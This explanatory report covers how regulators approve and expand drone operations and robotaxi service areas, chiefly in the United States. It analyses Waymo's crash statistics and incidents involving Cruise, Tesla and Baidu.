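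The FAA wants drones in higher-risk environments to detect aircraft that don't broadcast as well as those that do, Unmanned Airspace reports. The main disagreement is therefore over lower-risk areas, where drones would be allowed to rely on broadcasts alone and where many gliders and crop dusters fly.

Under the European Union's U-space rules, which have applied since January 2023, a country can designate airspace in which drone operators must use services for identification, flight authorisation and traffic information. Crewed aircraft that enter without air traffic control must make their positions electronically visible to those services, but the rules don't give drones priority over aircraft that can't detect them. Like the American proposal, this approach depends on pilots having working equipment.

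The FAA received about 3,100 substantive comments on Part 108, and more than half addressed right of way, according to DroneXL (2026). In January 2026 the agency reopened comments on right of way until 11 February. On 10 July it sent the final rule to the White House for review without making the text public, according to *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026). Ryan reported that the rule was still under review there on 3 December, four days before the statutory deadline for issuing it.

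### The plan for avoiding collisions

Part 108 would expand drone flights before the FAA has worked out its long-term replacement for ADS-B. The agency envisions all aircraft, including drones, sharing their positions electronically, with the first capabilities in place by about 2035. This would require two-way communication. Drones can now receive ADS-B signals but generally can't reply.

GAO found that the FAA had not identified the specific actions it would take to move drones into ordinary airspace. The FAA's technical roadmap shows work on detect and avoid for drones running from 2024 to 2030, but contains only four brief milestones, all in 2025 and 2026. FAA officials said they had limited resources and had concentrated on Part 108 and individual waivers.

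Several technologies could fill the gap. Researchers are adapting the collision-avoidance system used in airliners for small drones, which would allow a drone to choose a manoeuvre automatically. Direct radio links between aircraft could give the drone their positions. But the FAA told GAO that it had no long-term plan for these links and that the industry should determine its own needs. That leaves a coordination problem, because a drone company gains little from installing a radio that is incompatible with those on other aircraft.

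GAO recommended that the FAA assign roles to government and industry, estimate costs and set technical milestones. The Transportation Department agreed. Congress has also required an integrated plan for the future airspace by May 2027.

The FAA may reasonably decide not to wait for a complete new system while drone traffic is light. But it expects more than a million commercial drones in the United States, and denser traffic will strain methods that work for scattered flights. A regulator can limit flights in each area until detection improves, though operators would then face the local limits that a national rule was supposed to reduce.

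### Accidents and missing flight counts

Safety investigators told GAO that they had opened 37 investigations into drone incidents in the United States since 2006. Five concerned mid-air collisions between a drone and a crewed aircraft. These numbers don't provide a collision rate because they lack a count of flights and cover many kinds of drone. They also don't show how many collisions went unreported.

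Reserving airspace for drones or closing it to them doesn't physically keep anyone out, so the restriction can fail if someone ignores it. In January 2025 a privately operated drone hit a firefighting plane over Los Angeles and damaged its wing, although the FAA had closed the airspace to drones. The accident is weak evidence of how well approved delivery drones avoid aircraft.

Delivery drones have also failed in other ways. In December 2024, two Amazon drones fell during tests in Oregon after rain caused their sensors to give false altitude readings. The software registered the drones as landed and cut their motors. In October 2025, two Amazon drones hit the same construction crane in Arizona in quick succession. A system that detects only aircraft broadcasts would not detect a crane, and the second collision looks like a correlated failure.

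BEYOND's 48,383 BVLOS flights are too few to show that collisions are rare enough for mass delivery. Even if none of them hit another aircraft, the true rate could still be as high as one in 16,000 flights at 95% confidence, or about 60 collisions a year for a network making a million flights annually. The real rate may be far lower, but these flights can't establish that, especially since observers were present for most of them.

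Near misses are hard to count as well. Pilots report many drone sightings, but a pilot who glimpses a small object can easily misjudge its distance, and a pilot who never sees a drone files no report. Part 108 would require operators to submit safety data to the FAA. Records of how close drones came to other aircraft, along with flight hours, location and the sensors in use, would let the agency calculate near-miss rates and see which detection methods work.

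## How a robotaxi's service area is set and enlarged

A robotaxi shares the street from its first day there, whereas an aviation authority can clear other aircraft out of a block of sky for a drone trial. The robotaxi's software confines it by planning routes only on certain roads. In California, a company also needs a regulator's approval for those roads, and the approved area can be far larger than the area where the company carries passengers.

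### From design conditions to a geofence

Before the software drives in a new city, people usually drive the cars through its streets while the sensors record lanes, kerbs, signs and crossings. Engineers turn the recordings into a detailed map, which the routing software treats as a network of road segments joined at junctions. Engineers can close a segment or forbid one movement between segments, such as a left turn across fast traffic.

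A robotaxi's service area consists of the places the car can both reach and leave by permitted roads and turns, so a small exclusion can have a large effect. If engineers forbid one left turn, the car can often make three right turns around the block instead. But if they exclude the only road into a hillside neighbourhood of 40 streets, the service loses all 40, even if the car could drive them well.

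Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026), an application to California's Public Utilities Commission, describes a broad operational design domain. It includes every type of road from freeways to driveways, all speed limits, all hours, and all weather except widespread snow or ice on the road. Geography is the only tight limit. Waymo also reserves the right to restrict some or all of its cars at certain times of day, near certain road features or in certain weather, so the approved domain is a poor guide to where a car will drive on a given night. In 2026, for example, Waymo kept its cars off freeways for six weeks after trouble in construction zones, according to Maxwell's *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (2026).

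A robotaxi's operational design domain is a poor guide to what the car can do. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) points out that a design domain specifies where a system may operate but not what it must be shown to do there. Waymo's domain includes parking lots, for example, but that alone does not show whether a car can anticipate a driver reversing out of a bay or a child stepping out between parked vans. The paper proposes a list of 21 abilities for driving on highways, on city streets and at transport hubs.

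### When conditions change during a trip

A Waymo car slows down as fog or rain gets heavier. If conditions go beyond its limits, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, which California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. If a specialist is on board, the car also alerts them so they may take over and finish the trip; if not, it has to find somewhere to stop.

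Waymo's remote staff can help its cars but don't drive them. According to the company's 2020 account of its safety methods, a car contacts them when it detects something unexpected. They can confirm what the car has perceived, add context, or direct it to pull over because of a road closure far ahead. Waymo wrote that its cars don't need this help for anything safety-critical or urgent.

California's rules distinguish such a remote assistant from a remote driver, who steers or brakes in real time. During a half-second connection delay, a car going 30 miles per hour travels almost seven metres, so a remote driver's command to brake could easily arrive too late. A short delay matters less when an assistant is advising a car that has already stopped.

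A car can't wait indefinitely for advice, and many cars may need it at once. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each needing two minutes of help every two hours. On average, about 17 assistants will be busy. If a power cut knocks out the traffic lights and 500 cars ask for help within ten minutes, the company needs about 100 assistants. A company that staffs only for ordinary days will leave cars waiting in the road during such an outage.

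### How Waymo decides to release a car

In 2020 Waymo's readiness review began with performance criteria. Its engineers replayed recorded drives in simulation and analysed supervised driving to predict how often the cars would crash, fail to complete a trip or break a traffic rule. They compared the predicted crashes with a human benchmark adjusted for the area, giving the most weight to severe crashes, including those that would injure pedestrians or cyclists. The reviewers then had to judge the results as a whole.

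Waymo's Safety Board, a group of executives from its safety, engineering and product teams, handled the most important safety decisions. Slides by Victor (2021) show the final steps before a release as a readiness review, a recommendation to the board, and approval. Any critical problem found in the review delayed the release until engineers had dealt with it.

Waymo's approved service in the Phoenix area started small. In early 2020 it provided between 1,000 and 2,000 rides a week, of which 5 to 10%, or between 50 and 200, had no specialist on board. By that September Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million miles autonomously, but only 74,000 of those without a specialist. Even a crash-free record over those 74,000 miles would have shown only that the crash rate was no worse than about one in 25,000 miles, at 95% confidence, while RAND's figures put reported human crashes at about one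 in 526,000 miles. Waymo therefore had to base its decision to remove specialists mainly on simulation and supervised driving.

Waymo has since published more of its reasoning in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023), which organises the criteria for the car's behaviour partly by how severe a crash could be and by the car's role in the conflict. Considering the car's role separates a car that causes dangerous situations from one that responds badly to other people's mistakes. A single average crash rate could hide either weakness, because a car that cuts in too sharply might make up for it by being excellent at avoiding drivers who run red lights.

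*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out guidelines for approving a deployment, and Waymo (2025) describes the twelve criteria. Together, the criteria are meant to ensure that the system meets its requirements, performs well for the intended use and location, reduces known risks, and has monitoring that can catch new ones. Waymo uses several measures because it doesn't trust any one of them to capture the remaining risk. It also acknowledges that the industry has not agreed on how to show that a system is free of unreasonable risk.

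Waymo's own executives decide whether Waymo is ready, which is an obvious weakness. The 2020 paper calls the performance criteria conservative but does not give their numerical thresholds, so an outsider can't tell how narrowly a release passed. A regulator can partly make up for this by asking for the evidence.

### San Francisco and the two-agency permit ladder

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether autonomous cars may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers in them:

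| Stage | DMV permit | Commission programme for carrying passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Drivered testing | Drivered pilot, without fares |
| Testing with nobody at the wheel | Driverless testing | Driverless pilot, without fares |
| Commercial service | Deployment | Drivered or driverless deployment, with fares |

In San Francisco, Waymo took nearly three years to go from its first public riders to a service without a waiting list. Its staff first mapped the streets and tested cars there with specialists at the wheel. In August 2021 the company began offering rides to selected members of the public, still with a specialist on board, and the DMV issued Waymo its first deployment permit that September. Waymo employees began riding without a specialist in March 2022. The company applied in December 2022 to charge for driverless rides, and the commission approved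 the request in August 2023. Waymo dropped its waiting list in June 2024.

The two agencies examine different risks, and pedestrians depend mainly on the DMV for protection. Before issuing a deployment permit, the DMV must be satisfied that the cars don't pose an unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death. The commission reviews the company's passenger safety plan, which must explain how riders will identify the right car, get in and out safely and reach a member of staff, and how the company will respond to hostile people inside or outside the vehicle. These measures must also work for disabled passengers.

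### What California changed in 2026

California's new rules of April 2026 require more evidence before a company enlarges its service. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer that already has a deployment permit for an ordinary light vehicle to submit an updated safety case and complete at least 25,000 autonomous test miles throughout the new operational design domain, with or without a safety driver.

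A fleet of 20 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would complete the minimum mileage in under two weeks. A crash-free record over that distance would rule out only crash rates worse than about one per 8,300 miles. That is enough driving to expose frequent local problems, such as a junction that every car gets wrong, but not to prove that the cars are as safe as human drivers. The minimum is the same for one suburb as for a large part of the state. Spread over 18 counties, it comes to about 1,400 miles per county. The DMV can ask for more information and consult outside experts on the safety case.

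A company applying for its first deployment permit must also submit its test mileage, recent collision reports and a year's records of hard braking. For cars that don't rely on a person to take over, it must add a year's records of immobilised vehicles.

Seven kinds of change require a new application:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- an increase of more than 15 miles per hour in maximum speed
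- a new geographic area
- the removal of a restricted condition, such as snow
- a new vehicle model
- different days or hours of operation

A company doesn't need a new DMV application to add more cars or install new software. Because Waymo's approved domain already covers every road type, speed limit and hour, it is most likely to apply again for new areas or new types of vehicle. It could double its San Francisco fleet without applying, even though a larger fleet can block more streets when the same fault affects many cars. A company may state its expected fleet size in its safety case but doesn't have to. The DMV can order a company to reduce its fleet, but the company doesn't need approval before each increase.

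Since July 2026, the rules have also let police issue a notice when an autonomous car appears to break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). A deployment permit lasts until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up, so the state depends on continuing reports to notice when an old approval no longer makes sense.

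### The approval of 14 August 2026

Waymo's largest expansion in California so far began under the old rules. On 21 November 2025, the DMV approved more of Northern and Southern California and a new vehicle, the Ojai. The area now covers parts of 18 counties and includes Sacramento and San Diego. Waymo's description of its design domain otherwise stayed the same as in March 2025.

The commission still had to approve the passenger safety plan, and the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records how long this and earlier reviews took:

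| Area in the application | Waymo applied | Commission approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and parts of San Mateo County | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
| San José and more of the Peninsula | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
| Further parts of Northern and Southern California | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

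Nobody protested against the San José expansion, according to the California Public Utilities Commission (2025). The 2026 application received 29 supportive responses and two protests, from San Diego's transit agency and its taxi advisory committee. The agency feared that stalled cars could block streets or trolley tracks, as Waymo's had blocked streets during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. It also objected to the effect on taxis and wanted local governments to have a say in whether the service came to their areas.

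Commission staff concluded that none of these was a valid ground for protest. They could decide only whether the passenger safety plan met existing requirements. Road safety was the DMV's responsibility, and local control and competition with taxis belonged in a separate proceeding on the commission's policy.

This division of labour left a gap, because the DMV, which rules on road safety, had approved the new area a month before the power cut and so could not have considered the cut. The transit agency raised the problem with the commission, which doesn't rule on road safety. The commission did follow up one part of the issue in May, when its staff asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions. They also asked how it kept unaccompanied children out of its cars. Waymo described its incident teams, its measures for limiting disruption and its communication with riders. Staff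 found the answers responsive and the plan complete, but this did not establish that the measures would work in a blackout.

Permission to carry paying passengers throughout the new area took effect immediately, so San Diego and Sacramento had the same legal status on 14 August, but Waymo was further along in San Diego. It planned to begin driverless rides there later that summer while it continued to validate its technology in Sacramento, Maxwell reported. KALW's *Waymo expanding to Sacramento, San Diego* (2026) noted that the company had been testing in Sacramento for only weeks, with technicians in the cars.

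Safety was one reason for the gradual start. Waymo also had to set up depots and charging sites, according to eWeek's *Waymo Wins Approval for Wider Robotaxi Service Across California*. A slow rollout is therefore weak evidence of caution, because a company would need these sites even if it wanted to expand quickly. The state had already approved the whole area, so the order and pace of expansion within it were largely Waymo's choice.

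### Entry rules in Texas, Britain and Beijing

Texas requires much less before a company starts operating. Its 2017 law, Senate Bill 2205, allowed driverless cars without a special permit if they could obey traffic laws, met federal standards, and had a recording device and insurance. It also barred cities from adding their own rules. Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, requires state authorisation for commercial driverless service, but a company obtains it mainly by declaring that its vehicles meet the legal conditions and providing a plan for emergency crews. The law sets no minimum test mileage and doesn't require a safety case.

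Texas can restrict or withdraw an authorisation if the cars endanger the public, and federal rules require companies to report certain crashes wherever they happen. The state therefore relies mostly on evidence gathered during operation, some of which becomes available only after harm has occurred. Waymo may review its Dallas service as carefully as its San Diego one, but Texas doesn't require it to show the state that review, and a less careful company could start service there without doing one.

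Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires evidence before a vehicle enters service and while it operates. The government must decide that a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally before authorising it. The Act's safety principles must aim for authorised vehicles to drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers. A company remains legally responsible for how its authorised vehicles drive, and regulators can demand information, impose fines or withdraw the authorisation. Specialist inspectors can investigate incidents to find their causes without assigning blame.

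The British government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, but it brought forward a separate permit scheme for passenger pilots, planned for spring 2026. A taxi-like pilot needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. San Diego's transit agency had wanted local governments to have similar influence. Pilot permits last no more than five years, so an operator eventually has to apply again.

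Beijing has relied on a demonstration zone that it began building in the southern suburb of Yizhuang in 2020. In November 2021 the city let Baidu and Pony.ai charge for rides in an area of about 60 square kilometres with a safety driver at the wheel. In 2022 they could move the safety driver to the front passenger seat, and in 2023 they could offer paid rides with no staff in the car. Companies had to pass tests and build up mileage before advancing to the next stage, and their cars sent live data to a government monitoring platform.

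Beijing's approach requires evidence before each step and during operation, and gives officials a much closer view of the cars than officials in Texas have. But Beijing equipped many of the zone's junctions with roadside sensors that can share information with vehicles. If a car relies on that information, its record in the zone is weaker evidence of how it will drive on streets without the sensors.

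## What happened as robotaxi areas grew

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo publishes its mileage, so outsiders can work out how often its cars crash. Most of its competitors publish little or none, which is why much of what people know about robotaxi safety comes from Waymo.

### Waymo's crashes by city

The table compares Waymo's injury crashes with the number human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The 95% intervals use the exact Poisson method that Waymo uses for its crash rates, and treat the human rate as known.

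| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Injury crashes, Waymo | Injury crashes, human benchmark | Reduction (95% interval) | Crashes with serious injury or death, Waymo / benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 52 | 180 | 71% (62–78%) | 1 / 10 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 55 | 553 | 90% (87–93%) | 2 / 33 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 58 | 167 | 65% (55–74%) | 0 / 10 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 11 | 68 | 84% (71–92%) | 0 / 4 |
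| Atlanta | 8.6 | 7 | 56 | 87% (74–95%) | 0 / 2 |
| All | 271.3 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) | 3 / 58 |

Serious injuries and deaths together fell by 95% overall (interval 85–99%). Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle fell by 82% (77–85%), with 80 crashes compared with an expected 437.

The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence of safety than they look. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over Waymo's Atlanta mileage, and a fleet with the same crash rate would have a 15% chance of having none. In Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had ten, chance is an unlikely explanation for Waymo's result.

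The advantage also varies widely by type of crash. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles where human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, almost half of all their injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 169. A car has less control over being hit from behind than over hitting the vehicle ahead.

### Building the human benchmark

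Robotaxi companies must report every crash with an alleged injury to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. Human drivers fail to report about a third of their injury crashes to the police. Comparing reported crashes per mile would therefore make robotaxis look worse than they are.

Waymo bases its human crash rates on police records and traffic counts for the counties where it operates, and includes only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. It then raises the human injury rate by nearly half to allow for unreported crashes. It also gives more weight to the parts of each county where its own cars drive most, because crashes are more common on dense city streets. It does not adjust similarly for time of day, because the traffic counts are annual averages.

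The human benchmark counts every vehicle in a crash, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice. It does this because the total mileage includes both drivers' miles. The average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting each crash once would nearly halve the human rate and make Waymo look much worse by comparison.

Waymo has begun driving on freeways but doesn't yet have enough miles there to compare, and these percentages aren't evidence about freeway driving.

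San Francisco has the largest effect on the overall result because it accounts for more than half of the expected injury crashes but less than a third of the miles. Excluding it lowers Waymo's reduction in injury crashes from 82% to 73%. The city's benchmark is also the most sensitive to method. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times its figure for Phoenix. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, puts it at 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap. Most of the rest is probably due to geography, because IIHS used the whole urban area without weighting it towards the streets where Waymo drives.

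A comparison deliberately unfavorable to Waymo shows roughly how much the adjustments matter. Waymo's rate for all areas is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, including those that nobody reported to the police. The IIHS human rate is 1.49, with no correction for unreported crashes. Waymo still has 55% fewer injury crashes in this comparison, but the figure of 82% depends on adjustments that reasonable analysts could make differently.

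### What IIHS and the insurers found

In *Rise of the machines* (2026), IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger used another method to make a fair comparison. They read the written accounts of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% met that standard, even counting the doubtful ones. Most of the others were very minor bumps.

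Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Its rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06, with an interval from 60% to 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was about 3% higher than the human rate, but this is based on two crashes in roughly 555,000 miles.

The robotaxis rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers rear-ended the robotaxis 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, although the uncertainty interval for that figure just includes no difference.

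Insurance claims provide a third measure. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, counted claims from other people for damage or injury. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) recounts that Waymo had 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population over 25.3 million miles. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with drivers of the newest cars, which often brake automatically in an emergency, so the difference is not simply due to Waymo's cars being newer. Because Waymo took part in this research, the IIHS study is more independent.

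### The main criticisms

About half of Waymo's driverless cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, so they had no occupants who could be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect in crashes from all the companies that report to NHTSA. Someone was hurt in 66% of the more serious human-driven crashes but 28% of the driverless ones. When the driverless car had people inside, the share was 44%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap in severity.

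Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Its airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as its injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty seats don't explain the whole advantage, though the exact size of the injury reduction remains in doubt.

The companies also write the crash reports. Jang had a language model read them to decide which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the robotaxi had struck the other vehicle, but the model reached that conclusion in only seven. It tended to follow the company's framing even though Jang had instructed it to use only the geometry. Teoh and colleagues read similar accounts, so the same slant could have affected their judgements of who hit whom, but it would have much less effect on their total crash rate.

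Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes drunk, tired and distracted people. Waymo answers that its figures measure its effect on actual traffic, which includes those drivers. Both points are valid. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that a lower crash rate doesn't make a deployment "safe".

Hawkins reports in *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Crash rates do leave out other harm, such as the delay when a stopped car blocks the road. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, to be consistent with police records, which don't count untouched vehicles either.

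### Deaths and the 275-million-mile test

Waymo was driving more than four million miles a week in the summer of 2026, so it must have reached 275 million miles in total in early July. The classical test requires driving that far without a death. Waymo hasn't passed the test, because people have died in crashes involving its cars.

In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. That September in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing down. Another driver then hit the motorcyclist, who died. Both count as fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars, although its software probably caused neither death. A fair comparison with human drivers could exclude such crashes only if it also excluded human drivers who were not at fault, which is rarely possible with police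 data.

On the first basis, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on comparable roads, according to the IIHS figures. This is higher than RAND's figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage.

Waymo has classified three crashes as causing serious injury or death, so at most three of the crashes it has classified were fatal. Human drivers would be expected to have six such crashes over the same distance. The lower number is encouraging, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

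The classical test also assumes that the system does not change. Waymo's total of 271 million miles covers many software releases, several types of vehicle and five metropolitan areas. The company pools them because smaller samples would provide weaker evidence, and notes that researchers do the same when studying automatic braking. Pooling is a sensible way to measure the effect of the whole programme, but it is much less useful for judging next month's release. A bad release can drive many miles before it noticeably changes the pooled results.

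### Cruise, August 2023 to December 2024

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. On 10 August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. The city's fire chief had objected, and her department had already logged 55 cases of driverless cars interfering with its work that year.

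A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine that was heading to an emergency. Eight days after the commission's approval, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated, and Cruise agreed.

On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, seriously injuring her.

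This second movement was the technical failure. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to clear the lane. It had also lost track of the woman, who was under the car. An engineering review commissioned by Cruise concluded that an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and stopped to check. Pulling over was sensible after a minor collision, but nobody had programmed the software to rule out a person under the car first.

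The day after the crash, Cruise staff met officials and tried to show them a video of it, but didn't tell them that the car had dragged the pedestrian. According to the law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, the staff had meant to rely on the video to reveal the dragging, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some of the meetings. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The DMV said that it hadn't seen that part of the video and learned of it from another agency. Cruise's written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

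On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars posed an unreasonable risk to the public and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Two days later Cruise stopped running driverless cars nationwide. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a collision, and its chief executive resigned. NHTSA later fined Cruise $1.5 million over the incomplete reports. In a separate criminal case, Cruise admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

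Cruise fixed the software fault within weeks, but it never recovered from having concealed information from regulators. Regulators should treat concealment as the more serious failure because an agency that lets a company expand on the strength of its reports has no basis for that permission once it can't believe them.

Teoh and colleagues found that Cruise's driverless cars had 41 crashes that a person might have reported to the police, 38 of them in 2023. There is no published mileage from which to calculate a crash rate, so these counts can't show whether the expansion was premature.

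### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars began stopping for such buses and then driving past them.

According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software is designed to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how it predicts what other road users will do. After that, it sometimes treated a robotaxi waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and moved it on. A change to one part of the software had brought two reasonable rules from other parts into conflict, to wait for the bus and to keep out of its way.

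The first known case came on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company finished updating its cars on 17 November. At about two million miles a week, the fleet drove some 16 million miles in those eight weeks. The police issued 12 citations. Nobody was hurt, and a company that tracked only its crash rate would not have noticed the problem.

Austin's school district counted 19 times that Waymo cars illegally passed school buses, and asked the company to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. According to CBT News' *waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in texas*, Waymo refused to stop operating near schools and didn't explain why. In December, Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 cars, which already had the new software by then.

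The update didn't solve the problem. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. It sent its remote staff a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, one of them following the Waymo.

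Human drivers make this mistake too. In this case, the error came from a human who was helping the Waymo because it was uncertain, and the car would have done better without that help.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has received no school-bus citations since March. The lack of citations may reflect a later improvement, but schools close for the summer and citations depend on someone recording the violation.

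As robotaxis drove in more areas, a similar problem appeared at roadworks. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, and the company suspended its service that evening.

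Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights on the day of the power cut. The cars also sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm what their sensors had detected. These checks normally cause little delay, but during the power cut so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo said it would give its software information about power cuts so that the cars could cross dark junctions more decisively.

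A small launch would probably not have revealed the fault, because remote staff would have promptly answered ten cars at a few dark junctions. Engineers could still have found it by simulating a blackout's demand on those staff.

Waymo's safety figures omit most of the street blockages because they include a stalled car only if something hits it. So they can't show whether Waymo's cars delay ambulances and fire engines more often than human drivers do. To find out, cities would need to record every obstruction by any vehicle and how long it lasted.

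### The collision in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near her school in Santa Monica, California. An empty Waymo hit her, and she had minor injuries. The company said the car had braked from 17 miles per hour to 6 before the impact.

Waymo argued that this showed the benefit of its system because, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. That comparison concerns how quickly the car reacted once she was visible. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car was cautious enough before that. The car was near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked cars in view.

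Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes the same distance as stopping from about 16 mph. If the car had been going one or two miles per hour slower when it began to brake, at the same place and equally hard, it would have stopped before reaching her. A driver who expected a child to run out might well have been going even slower. Waymo's comparison may therefore be correct without answering the regulator's question.

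In its preliminary findings in March, the NTSB confirmed the heavy braking and found no evidence of speeding, according to Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026). The board did not determine the cause and continued to examine how such systems anticipate sudden movements by pedestrians.

### Tesla and Baidu

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides to invited customers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car. Within about ten weeks, it expanded the service area from roughly 20 square miles to more than 170. It kept the employees on board during this expansion and began removing them from some cars in January 2026. Its San Francisco Bay Area service started with an employee in the driver's seat because Tesla had no California permit for driverless rides.

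Tesla's early record reflects how the software and these employees performed together. Outsiders couldn't judge the decision to remove the employees without knowing how often they had intervened, and Tesla didn't publish that.

Tesla had reported 14 crashes in Austin to NHTSA by the middle of January 2026. Several news outlets divided such counts by an estimate of Tesla's mileage and concluded that its cars crash several times as often as human drivers. The comparison is unreliable because it sets every crash Tesla had to report against only those crashes that people chose to report. IIHS judged that only 17% of the crashes Waymo reported from 2021 to 2024 with nobody at the wheel might have been reported to the police. NHTSA has since raised the threshold for reporting minor damage, so the same percentage can't be assumed for Tesla. IIHS also couldn't have read Tesla's accounts of its Austin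 crashes, because Tesla had asked NHTSA to keep them confidential. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to bar companies from redacting the entire account of a crash.

Baidu, whose Apollo Go service is among the largest in China, removed its safety staff in stages, including in Beijing. By the autumn of 2025 it reported 140 million kilometres (87 million miles) of fully driverless driving and one airbag deployment for every 10.1 million kilometres, or about 0.16 per million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.05 counting only airbags in its own cars and 0.29 counting those in any vehicle involved. Baidu's figure falls between the two, so it is unclear which company has the lower rate without knowing which vehicles Baidu counted. China has no public file of crash reports like NHTSA's that could be used to check Baidu's figure.

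Some of Baidu's failures resemble Waymo's. In August 2025 one of its cars drove into a construction pit in Chongqing with a passenger inside. On 31 March 2026 at least 100 of its cars stopped on the roads of Wuhan, some of them in fast traffic. Police attributed the stoppage to a system failure. Baidu's airbag rate does not measure how long cars stay stopped.

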